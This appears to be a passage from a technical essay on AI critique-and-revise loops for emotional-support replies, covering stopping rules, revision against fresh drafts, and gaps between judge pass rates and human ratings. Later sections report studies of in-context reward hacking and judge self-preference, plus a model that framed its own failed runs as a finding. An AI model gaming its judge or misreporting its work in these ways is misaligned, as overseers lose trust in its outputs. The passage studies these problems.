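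The first revision raised the pass rate from 75.57% to 88.27%, fixing 52% of the failed drafts. The second fixed 46% of those still failing. Fresh drafts would not necessarily have done better, even though 75.57% of first drafts passed. That figure is an average over all conversations, and failed drafts come disproportionately from the hard ones, where a fresh draft is also more likely to fail.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 60% of conversations are easy, where any draft has a 95% chance of passing, and 40% are hard, where the chance is 46%. The table compares the real loop with one that redraws failed replies without feedback.

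| Replies accepted | Real loop, with revision (%) | Invented case, fresh drafts only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 75.57 | 75.4 |
| After one more try | 88.27 | 88.2 |
| After two more tries | 93.65 | 93.7 |

Fresh drafts written without feedback could explain the published pass rates almost exactly. This is not evidence that the feedback did nothing, because a close fit is easy with three numbers free to choose. The pass rates also fit a case in which fresh drafts always pass in about three quarters of conversations and never pass in the rest. Revision would then account for every reply that failed at first and later passed.

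Annotators mostly preferred the revised reply to the rejected draft, but they might also have preferred a fresh draft that the judge accepted. So the human comparison doesn't show whether revising works better than writing a new draft either.

Extra tries alone cannot explain the gains that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 made on RefineBench. If a model passes on a share p of first answers, at least one of n independent answers will pass in at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of cases, and in fewer if the cases differ in difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 29.5%, so five independent answers could have reached at most 1 − 0.705⁵ ≈ 83%. When told which items it had failed, it reached 94.7% by its fifth answer. For Claude Opus 4.1, the limit is 64% and the result was 98.4%. The feedback must have contributed something, though part of its value may be that checklist items give away bits of the answer.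 For GPT-3.5's support replies, the same formula gives a limit of 98.5%, above the 93.65% that the loop achieved, so extra tries could account for the whole gain.

### Revision against fresh drafts

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran both missing comparisons on small code models. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote Python programs for 378 tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

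| What the retry prompt adds | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed program and its test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Retrying with test results scored 12.2 points higher than no retries at 1.5B, but 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts. It also had no statistically reliable advantage over retrying with the empty notice.

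Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better. Across six model configurations, seeing the failed program lowered scores by 13.8 points for the weakest model, which solved 20% of tasks on its first try, and by 1.9 points for the strongest, which solved 71%.

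Feedback can even make results worse. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) compared ways of using three model calls on a program-verification task. Independent attempts succeeded in 59.0% of cases and a loop with dummy feedback in 49.3%. A loop with real feedback succeeded in only 27.1%, barely more than the 26.4% for a single attempt. The two loops had the same structure, so most of the loss relative to independent attempts came from the content of the feedback.

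*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several methods with repeated sampling and a majority vote on math problems, using the same number of generated tokens for each. The methods were reliably better than majority voting in none of the 36 comparisons and reliably worse in ten. Self-Refine on a 7B model scored 3.6 and 6.3 points lower than majority voting on two sets of problems. It was as accurate as a single ordinary answer but used nearly five times as many tokens.

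That is a harsh test for revision, because the models had to criticise themselves without outside feedback. Voting isn't an option for support replies, but Mirzaei also tested an alternative, having the model pick the best of eight answers. For the smaller models, this was clearly worse than voting, but at 7B the difference was only one or two points and could have been chance.

These comparisons need careful scoring. In formal theorem proving, *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) describes labelling errors that had inflated the scores of baselines without repair far more than those of the repair conditions. Scoring errors are a greater risk when an AI judges empathy, because such a judge is far less dependable than a proof checker.

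Support systems may still do better to revise a rejected reply than to redraw it. The clearest losses from revising are in small models, on tasks where a failed attempt often starts from the wrong idea. A rejected support reply is usually mostly fine, since at least two thirds of GPT-3.5's failed on only one facet. Revising such a reply keeps its good parts, which a fresh draft could lose.

A loop could also choose between revising a reply and starting again. *SELF-REDRAFT* (2025) had models recommend, for each failed program, whether to refine it or start again. The gain over refinement alone was larger for models that were better at recognizing when to start again. Facet verdicts offer a simpler way to choose, since the loop could revise a reply that fails on one facet and replace a reply that fails on all three. Alternatively, it could name the failed facet in the prompt for a new draft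 without showing the old one.

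## How many rounds to allow

A loop needs a rule for when to stop, whether it revises rejected replies or samples new ones. Too few rounds leave bad replies unrepaired, while extra rounds take time and money and can spoil a reply that was already good.

### Three stopping rules

The simplest rule is a fixed number of rounds. Constitutional AI works this way, with four revisions for every reply. The rule needs no judge and uses a predictable amount of compute, but it revises good drafts as many times as bad ones.

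If the loop stops as soon as the judge accepts a reply, only rejected replies are revised. Without a limit on rounds, though, the loop may never end. The judge might keep rejecting a sound reply that the revising model has no reason to change, or two facets might have requirements that no single reply can meet.

Acceptance with a budget stops the loop when the judge accepts the reply or the rounds run out. Wang and colleagues used this rule with a budget of two rounds, and GPT-3.5's replies went through an average of 0.36 revisions. Always running two rounds would have meant 2 revisions per reply. If later rounds had gone as well as the second, a loop with no limit would have averaged about 0.50, so the budget prevents few revisions on average. Its purpose is to stop the loop in the rare conversation where no revision ever passes.

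### What to return when the budget runs out

The GPT-3.5 loop returned the last version, which is the easiest choice to program but may be no better than the draft.

Returning the best version requires a way to rank the versions. Counting failed facets is crude, because at least two thirds of GPT-3.5's rejected drafts failed on only one facet, and any revision that also fails on one ties with the draft. A designer could break ties by ranking the facets, so that a reply with unrequested advice ranks above one that makes no sense.

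A refusal makes sense when almost any answer could be dangerous, but it is a poor choice when someone has just described their grief, because "I can't help with that" is colder than most of the replies it would replace.

The loop could also refer the conversation to a person. After two rounds, 6.35% of GPT-3.5's replies still failed. If failures were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have a 48% chance of at least one referral. The real figure would be lower if failures cluster in difficult conversations, but a service would still need a lot of staff. It could reduce the number of referrals by referring only certain failures, such as replies that blame the user.

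### What each round repaired

The repair rate is the share of revised replies that the judge then accepts. The table shows this rate for GPT-3.5, calculated from the published pass rates. The third row is an extrapolation based on the assumption that the second round's repair rate would hold.

| Round | Replies revised (% of all) | Newly accepted (% of all) | Repair rate | Pass rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
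| 1 | 24.43 | 12.70 | 52% | 88.27% |
| 2 | 11.73 | 5.38 | 46% | 93.65% |
| 3 (extrapolated) | 6.35 | 2.91 | 46% | 96.6% |

The repair rate is a better guide than the gain in the pass rate when deciding whether to add a round. The gain roughly halves each time, but each round also revises fewer replies. The first round took 1.9 revisions for each newly accepted reply and the second took 2.2. A third round at the second round's repair rate would also take 2.2.

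If the repair rate fell by another six points in the third round, the pass rate would reach 96.2% instead of 96.6%. Even if the repair rate stayed at 46%, it would take six rounds to bring the share of failing replies below 1%.

The repair rate could fall because the remaining conversations are harder. It could also fall because the judge's false alarms build up among the rejected replies. An earlier example had a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate on each of three facets, and 39% of the drafts it rejected were sound. Suppose that each revision gets 66% of the bad replies accepted but only 30% of the sound ones, because a sound reply contains no real fault to correct. Of every 100 rejected drafts, these would remain:

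| | Bad, still rejected | Sound, still rejected | Sound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 61 | 39 | 39% |
| After one round | 21 | 27 | 57% |
| After two rounds | 7 | 19 | 73% |

These invented numbers give repair rates of 52% and 46%, the same as the published ones. Other combinations would fit equally well, so the match isn't evidence that GPT-3.5's remaining failures were mostly false alarms. But if they were, a third round would mainly rewrite sound replies, and refusing to answer once the round limit is reached would mainly withhold sound replies.

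### Why the pass rate could only rise

Let A_t be the share of replies accepted by the end of round t, and r_(t+1) the repair rate in the next round. Accepted replies leave the loop and keep their verdicts, so

A_(t+1) = A_t + (1 − A_t) × r_(t+1).

A repair rate can't be negative, so the pass rate can't fall, even if every revision makes the reply worse.

The pass rate can rise even if the replies don't improve. Suppose a judge ignores the text and passes 75.57% of replies at random. The recorded pass rate would be 75.57% for first drafts, 94.0% after one round and 98.5% after two, which is a bigger rise than GPT-3.5's.

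Judging the final replies again would expose the random judge, because about 24% of them would now fail. Exposing a judge that makes the same mistakes every time would take a different judge or human readers.

Pass rates for individual facets are slightly better evidence, because they can fall if revisions introduce more faults than they fix. All three rose for GPT-3.5, at least according to the judge.

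### Self-Refine, round by round

Madaan and colleagues let the stopping rule vary by task. Their algorithm calls a function, stop(fb_t, t), where fb_t is the feedback on version t. The function either stops after a set number of rounds or looks for a signal in the feedback, such as a score. No task gets more than four rounds. The same model writes the reply and the feedback, so a stop based on feedback relies on the model's assessment of its own work.

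For dialogue, the feedback covers several aspects of a reply. In one published example, a user is interested in playing table tennis, and the model replies that it's a great way to socialise and stay active. The "Engaging" feedback is that the reply contains nothing about the game or how to play it, and the "User understanding" feedback is that it misses the user's needs and state of mind. The revised reply describes the skills involved and asks whether the user has played before.

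Fixing one aspect can make another worse, so the last version isn't always the best. Madaan and colleagues saw this when they had models invent acronyms. Their basic algorithm returns the last version, but for tasks like this they also had the model score each aspect, which helps select a balanced version.

In dialogue, GPT-4's refined replies scored 74.6% on preference and its first drafts 25.4%. The two scores add up to 100, so the refined reply won about three times in four, which Madaan and colleagues describe as a gain of 49.2 points. For GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, which like GPT-4 are now obsolete, the refined replies won 63.6% and 59.9% of the time.

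Madaan and colleagues published scores by round, averaged over the three models, for three other tasks: making programs faster, reversing the sentiment of a text, and writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given concepts.

| Task | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster programs | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversed sentiment | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Required concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

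The first round produced 74% of the total gain for programs and 55% for required concepts. For sentiment it produced only 34%, slightly less than the second round. A sentence with 30 required concepts still has a lot to fix after one revision, which may be why that task kept improving. The results for dialogue aren't broken down by round, so they don't show how many rounds a conversational reply needs.

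In another comparison, people preferred one refined output to all four fresh ChatGPT drafts. This result favours revision over extra tries more clearly than the later results on maths and code do.

### Stopping too early

Extra rounds don't help if the judge accepts every answer. When ChatGPT gave feedback on its own answers to maths problems, it said "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and Self-Refine raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues report gains of over 5% when an outside source could identify wrong answers.

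Newer models can have the same problem. Qin, Cao and Xie (2026), in *ATLAS*, ran a version of Self-Refine on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of eight attempts per question. The critic usually accepted the first draft, and on three of the four benchmarks the loop averaged between 1.05 and 1.68 attempts. In another version, they instructed the critic to keep rejecting drafts until there were at least three. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

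| Benchmark | One answer | Stop when the critic accepts | At least three drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified (100 expert questions) | 48.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (175 programming problems) | 77.1 | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions) | 83.3 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| BabyVision (388 visual puzzles) | 19.6 | 21.4 | 21.1 |

The longer loop got five, three and five more questions right on the first three benchmarks, and one fewer on the last. These differences are small, and the extra rounds may not explain them. The longer loop also used a more sceptical critic, which was instructed to set the draft's reasoning aside, form a fresh view and answer five probing questions about possible weaknesses. Better criticism alone could have produced the gains.

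In Qin and colleagues' own method, a controlling model requests independent solutions one at a time, without revising them, and decides when it has enough to write a final answer. It used all eight allowed attempts on only one of 861 questions, so the limit was a safeguard and the model's decision to stop nearly always determined the number of attempts.

### Going on too long

A loop that never accepts an answer will keep rewriting good ones. Wang and Li (2023), in *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models*, ran Self-Refine for a fixed two rounds on three open models that were weak even then. The models answered multiple-choice questions from BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and BBQ, a test of social bias. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

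| Model and benchmark | No revision | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, BBH | 42.4 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA, BBH | 26.1 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, BBH | 24.9 | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| Flan-T5, BBQ | 76.6 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| LLaMA, BBQ | 24.7 | 23.1 | 12.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, BBQ | 26.0 | 34.4 | 32.4 |

Wang and Li write that performance declines after two iterations, but most of the decline came in the first. They explain that the model can't tell whether its answer is right, so it keeps revising correct ones. In a published case, the feedback prompt is "Why is this answer wrong?", which presupposes a mistake. The models also had trouble writing useful feedback, and in that case the feedback mostly repeated the question. The results are a reason not to force revisions on a weak model, but they are little help in deciding how many rounds to allow a current one.

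Results can also get worse when the loop has an acceptance rule. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns questions into SQL database queries. The system stops revising a query once it passes automatic checks and an AI judge finds that it covers the question. The researchers scored the queries by their results when run on the database, so this score could fall even though the judge's pass rate could not.

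On the Spider benchmark, the first three rounds raised GPT-5's accuracy from about 85% to 95% and that of the small model Qwen3-8B from 59.5% to 78.4%. After that, the strongest models stayed level or slipped slightly. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 to 8 points from the third round to the sixth, so at least five in every 100 queries were right after three rounds and wrong after six.

Mohr and colleagues found cases where an early revision invented a table or a condition, and later revisions built on the mistake instead of removing it. A support reply could go wrong in the same way. If a revision wrongly assumes the person is divorced, later rounds may make the remark about the divorce kinder but leave the assumption in place.

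They also compared coarse feedback with feedback that located and categorised each error. On Spider, GPT-4o was more accurate with the detailed feedback (93.8% against 90.7%) but took an average of 3.1 rounds instead of 2.3. A loop that gives feedback on separate facets may likewise need a slightly higher limit on rounds than one that gives a single overall verdict.

### Weighing another round against its cost

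Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat the number of rounds as an optimal-stopping problem, the branch of decision theory that covers when to sell an asset or end a test. After every round, the loop either stops and takes the value of its current result or pays for another round. The aim is to maximise

E[g(x_τ) − cτ].

Here τ is the number of rounds before stopping, and x_τ is the score at that point, from 0 to 1. The function g(x) is the value of a result with score x, c is the cost of one round, and E is the average over the randomness in the model's output. Hammar and colleagues set g(x) = βx, where β is the value of a perfect score.

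With at most N rounds, the best achievable value from score x after k rounds is

V_k(x) = max{ g(x), −c + E[V_(k+1)(x′)] },

where x′ is the score after the next round. The first term is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of paying for one more round and then deciding again. At the limit the loop has to stop, so V_N(x) = g(x), and the other values follow by working backwards.

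In general, the score at which to stop could depend on how many rounds are left. Hammar and colleagues prove that a single threshold is optimal for every round under these conditions:

- The loop keeps the best version so far, so the score never falls.
- A higher score now doesn't lead to a lower score after the next round.
- The higher the score, the smaller the expected improvement.
- Each round costs the same, and value rises in proportion to the score.

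The loop should then stop as soon as

β × E[x′ − x] ≤ c,

that is, when the value of the expected improvement no longer exceeds the cost of a round. Looking one round ahead is enough. If the next round isn't worth its cost, no later round will be either, because the score can't drop and a higher score leaves less to gain.

One round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent. If a perfect score is worth a dollar, another round pays for itself when the expected improvement is more than 0.01. If a perfect score is worth only a cent, no round can pay for itself, so the loop should return the first draft.

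Hammar and colleagues tested critique-and-revise loops on programming tasks from EffiBench with Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1. Code that failed its tests scored 0, and working code scored higher if it used less time and memory. They first ran ten rounds on each of 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, but every round added about the same cost.

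The researchers used these runs to estimate how much each model tends to improve from a given score, then computed a threshold for each of four values of β. On 50 other tasks, the threshold balanced value and cost better than fixed budgets of one to six rounds and an earlier adaptive method, for all three models and all four values of β. The best fixed budget was small when quality was worth little and increased as quality was worth more, so no single number of rounds was best for every purpose.

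### When the judge can be wrong

In Hammar and colleagues' loop, a bad revision wastes only that round, because the program runs the code to find the best version so far and keeps it. If rounds took no time or compute, using all ten would be sensible. In a loop for support replies that returns the last version, the score can fall, so the proof no longer applies, and the right threshold may depend on how many rounds are left.

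Keeping the version with the highest score helps only as far as the scores are accurate. Suppose every version of a reply deserves 0.50, but the judge's scores vary randomly around that with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of three scores would average about 0.58, and the highest of eleven about 0.66. Ten rounds of revision would then appear to raise quality by 0.16, even though the reply had not improved.

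A judge that gives only pass or fail verdicts doesn't supply a graded score, so the decision depends on the chance of a real repair. For a reply that the judge has rejected, another round is worthwhile if

r × B > c + d,

where r is the chance that the revision turns a bad reply into a good one, B is the benefit when it does, c is the cost of the round, including the person's wait, and d is the expected harm from revising a reply that was already fine.

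The judge's repair rate can greatly overstate r. In the invented example above, where 73% of the replies still failing after two rounds were sound, the judge would accept 40% of them after a third round. Only 18% would be real repairs, and the rest would be sound replies that the judge had stopped rejecting. A developer can estimate r by having people compare a sample of replies before and after each round. The budget should end when the real repairs from another round would no longer justify its cost and damage.

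### Limits in current tools

Developers can now buy or download ready-made loops of this kind, mostly for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools such as web search. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a beta feature in which a separate grader scores an agent's work on each criterion of a rubric independently. The grader has its own context window, so the agent's choices during the task don't influence it. LangChain's *Grading rubrics* describes a similar beta feature in LangChain's software for building agents, where the work has to pass every criterion (the all-must-pass rule).

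| | Anthropic | LangChain |
|---|---|---|
| Default limit | 3 iterations | 3 gradings |
| Highest limit | 20 | None stated |
| When the limit is reached | One closing message from the agent, with no further grading | The run ends with a status that records it |
| When the rubric doesn't fit the task | The run ends as "failed" | The run ends as "failed" |

LangChain's limit counts gradings, including the first, so its default allows two revisions, the same as the GPT-3.5 loop. Both tools at least record that the work never passed, unlike a loop that silently returns its last version. In LangChain this is easy to miss, because the final grading still reads "needs_revision" and the program stores a separate record that the loop reached its limit.

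*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's feature, describes a run with a limit of five rounds in which an agent wrote a brief with citations on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The first draft met five of the seven coverage requirements. One of its two faults was citing a news article for a company's losses when the rubric required the company's official annual or quarterly report. The first revision cited a press release filed with the regulator instead, which the grader also rejected. The second revision passed. The whole run took about 13 minutes, which is fine for a research brief but far too long for someone waiting for comfort.

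Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader will approve everything by default unless the rubric makes it look for evidence. They consider an overly strict grader the lesser problem because it only adds a round, while a lenient one lets a bad version through. The SQL results show that an added round isn't always harmless, since extra rounds made the smaller models' work worse.

If every run still has the same kind of fault when it reaches the limit, the writing model can't act on the feedback, and the developer is paying for rounds that don't converge. Raising the limit is unlikely to help.

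## Why AI-judged helpfulness can differ from human judgement

A loop's pass rate can rise more than its replies improve, for four reasons. The judge may make random errors. The facets may omit something that people value, such as whether advice is sound. The judge and the writing model may both miss the same kind of fault. Repeated revision may also push replies towards features the judge rates highly, such as stock phrases of sympathy that readers find tiresome. Designers need to tell these causes apart because most remedies work on only one or two of them.

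### Random error is enough

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 replies, 700 good and 300 bad. The judge makes random errors on 10% of good replies and 10% of bad ones. It accepts 630 of the good drafts and 30 of the bad ones (66% of the total) and sends the other 340 back for revision. Each revision has an even chance of being good, whether or not the rejected reply was good. The table shows what happens to the replies over two rounds (the half replies are averages).

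| Replies judged | Good, accepted | Bad, accepted | Good, rejected | Bad, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drafts | 630 | 30 | 70 | 270 |
| 340 first revisions | 153 | 17 | 17 | 153 |
| 170 second revisions | 76.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 76.5 |

The pass rate after each round is the share of replies the judge has accepted so far. The share of truly good replies also includes good ones the judge rejected in the latest round, because the loop returns those too if it stops there.

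| | Pass rate | Truly good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| After one round | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| After two rounds | 91.5% | 86.8% |

The share of good replies rises by 16.8 points, but the pass rate rises by 25.5. The pass rate starts below the share of good replies because the judge wrongly rejects 70 good drafts and wrongly accepts only 30 bad ones. Rejected replies are judged again in later rounds, so by the end only 8.5 good replies remain rejected. Accepted replies never go back to the judge, so wrong acceptances are not corrected, and their number grows from 30 to 55.5. With no limit on rounds, the pass rate would reach 100% and the share of good replies 93.6%.

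An error rate of 10% is realistic, since a human annotator disagreed with Wang and colleagues' judge on 12% of the replies in their sample. But nobody measured how often GPT-3.5's revisions were truly good, so this example can't show how much of the published rise was real.

### A missing facet

In an invented example, someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday because she has always hated them. The model answers, "That must hurt so much. She clearly doesn't care about you." The first sentence of the reply passes on empathy. The reply also passes on communication skill, because it doesn't advise, order or blame the person, and on coherence, because it responds to what they wrote. But it treats a guess about the sister as a fact, and none of the three facets covers that.

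Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, call this kind of behaviour endorsement. It includes agreeing with the person's explanation of events and with their moral judgement of somebody else. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts once with no persona, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges from other companies scored every reply on nine behaviours, which a statistical analysis sorted into soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing.

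The friend and therapist personas both soothed more than the default. The friend persona also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist persona endorsed less and reframed more. Endorsement had almost no correlation with soothing (0.04), so a high soothing score is almost useless for predicting whether a reply endorsed a doubtful story.

People's helpfulness ratings would not have exposed the difference between the default, friend and therapist replies. Chi and colleagues showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults, who rated their helpfulness from 0 to 4. The average was 2.73 for the default replies, 2.87 for the friend replies and 2.78 for the therapist replies. The same adults also checked the replies for each named behaviour, and their majority vote found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked. The AI judges agreed more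 closely with the trained raters, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 against the raters' average.

An AI judge assigned the right facet can catch something that most readers miss. Chi and colleagues suggest checking replies for strong endorsement and adding a reframing step where appropriate. They have not tested this, but it would fit easily into a critique-and-revise loop.

The facet would need careful wording because endorsement is sometimes right. A person whose employer cheated them may need to hear that it was unfair, but under the all-must-pass rule, a ban on agreement would send a reply that said so back for revision. The criterion should target replies that treat an uncertain interpretation as settled. Even the two trained raters agreed only moderately on endorsement (kappa 0.40), and the study didn't track whether endorsement made people feel worse later.

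### Faults that the judge and the writer both miss

Even with the right facets, a fault will survive if neither the writing model nor the judge can detect it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by adding faults to good answers to hard questions, mostly about code and maths. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts was missing the condition that limited it to those accounts, so it would have deleted every account.

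A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with feedback describing the fix and once without. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the planted faults with feedback and 86.3% without. The small model Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. On faults that real users had complained about, the rates with and without feedback were 89% and 70% for Gemini, and 53% and 26% for Qwen.

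The researchers next selected the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. The table shows how often it chose the revision that fixed the fault, with ties counted as mistakes.

| Writer of the revisions | Planted faults | Real users' complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 54% |

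The judge could detect the faults. When it compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in its faults, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Problems arose after a full rewrite, when the two versions differed in many ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style and fewer of substance, and the judge tended to favour the stylistic changes.

A stronger judge helped only when it was much stronger than the writer. On Qwen3-8B's answers, Qwen3-8B itself chose the repaired version 67.6% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it about 81% of the time. But on Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 54.4% and 54.6%. It isn't clear whether this is because the two models are close in ability or because they belong to the same family.

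The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted faults. An AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and human checkers agreed with it well on planted faults (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real ones (0.24). The test also compared two answers, whereas the three-facet judge reads one reply at a time. Still, a reply that misreads someone's situation is a similar kind of fault. If the person answers, "I told you I can't talk to my family," a live system could feed that information, which both models failed to use, into the next revision.

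Current frontier models still make mistakes that they don't recognise. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An AI judge that drew the same conclusion would have praised the finding. Newer models also fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

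### Judges that favour their own text

Many loops use one model both to write and to judge, which adds the risk of self-preference, a tendency to judge one's own output more kindly than it deserves. A high score for its own text is not enough to prove this, because the text may be good or the judge may be lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore compared mistakes. They looked only at criteria that a reply had failed, and computed

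self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The researchers began with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test, so the correct verdict did not depend on taste. On the coding tests, most of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 1.78 and GPT-5 about 20. GPT-5's ratio makes the problem look worse than it is, because 97% of its verdicts were correct and it very rarely passed other models' failures. On the instruction-following tests, the ratios were much closer to 1, and only two were reliably above 1.

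In medical conversations, where criteria such as tone are subjective, six of the 12 judges were reliably easier on their own replies and four were reliably harsher. Self-preference shifted some models' total scores by up to 10 points, and criteria about communication and emergency referrals were among the most vulnerable to it. The reference verdicts came from a vote of five AI judges, so biases that all five share would not show up.

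Judging one criterion at a time also produced more self-preference than judging all of them together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away its own failures. The effect is small, so a separate call for each criterion remains a sensible default.

In the example of 1,000 drafts, self-preference would widen the gap between the final pass rate and the share of truly good replies. If the judge passed 15% of the bad replies instead of 10% because it had written them, the final pass rate would be 92.7% and the share of truly good replies 85.3%. The gap would grow from 4.7 points to 7.3.

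The GPT-3.5 loop avoided direct self-preference because its judge was a separate LLaMA model. Self-Refine is open to this bias at every step because it uses the same model to write, critique and revise a reply.

### Revision towards the judge's taste

Reward hacking, a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, means raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose. In-context reward hacking happens when revision alone, with no training, raises the judge's score without a matching improvement in the reply's quality.

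In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked for reward hacking in the editing of 23 college application essays written by people. One model played both judge and author. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10, both overall and on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. It also wrote suggestions, and the author then rewrote the essay. The loop had no acceptance rule and always made five revisions, so each run produced six versions, including the original.

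The researchers ran every essay through four settings with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for 92 runs per model. The settings differed in whether the judge and the author could see one or three earlier iterations of the exchange. Human raters then scored the essays with the same rubric. All 23 raters were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three of them scored each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

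With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. As the essays were revised, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and then levelled off, while the human scores fell for the last version. Conventions was the only item on which both scores kept rising. For depth, details and style, the human scores stopped rising after one revision or fell in the last few.

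In one published run, the judge raised an essay's score for details from 5 to 8 after a revision that mostly reworded it. In the essay, a student describes the morning when most of a choral speaking team failed to turn up for practice. The judge had asked for more vivid sensory description. The revision changed "I felt a shadow enveloping me" to "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me", which is arguably less vivid, yet the judge praised the revised essay's sensory descriptions.

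The original essay ended with a light remark that the team had made the district's top three. The second revision added two solemn sentences about trust and leadership after that remark, and the judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. The author then resubmitted the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered the details score from 9 to 7, so the scores also contained random error.

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each version as an offline judge, which saw none of the earlier exchange and had no influence on the revisions. With GPT-3.5, the offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. Something in the conversation therefore seems to have inflated the scores GPT-3.5 gave during it. If GPT-3.5 were unable to notice certain flaws, the offline judge should have missed them too. An omitted criterion can't explain the gap either, because people and models used the same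 rubric.

The history settings support the same conclusion. When the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier iterations, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and more so with three iterations than with one. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues think that a shared history leads the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Alternatively, a judge that can see its old suggestions may give credit for following them, whether or not they helped. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. With only 23 essays, a gap that isn't significant could also still be real.

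The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores rose towards the end instead of falling. Both models are obsolete, and results from two models aren't enough to establish that the problem fades as models improve.

The three-facet loop is less prone to this problem than the essay loop. Its judge gets no earlier drafts or verdicts. Accepted replies also leave the loop, so about three quarters of GPT-3.5's drafts were never revised to satisfy the judge. A loop that keeps its full history and includes a request for a higher score in every round is much more like the essay experiment.

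An AI judge's preferences can also come from the wording of its criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether a rubric's wording can affect the verdict independently of the reply. Designers can check for this by giving the judge each criterion with a blank or unrelated reply. If the judge still marks some criteria as met, their wording is affecting the verdict.

### Which people to ask

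"Human judgement" can mean the verdict of a trained expert, an ordinary reader or the person who needed support, and these often differ. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of 200 support conversations by three communication experts, crowdworkers and three AI models. The ratings covered 21 questions from four sets of criteria, including the empathy framework by Sharma and colleagues that the three-facet judge uses.

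Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and only 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. The AI figure uses the median of the experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert, so it doesn't mean that the model was better than the experts. The results for five of the questions were:

| Behaviour in the reply | Experts with one another | AI judge with experts |
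|---|---|---|
| Warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Exploring the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Showing understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Unrequested advice | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

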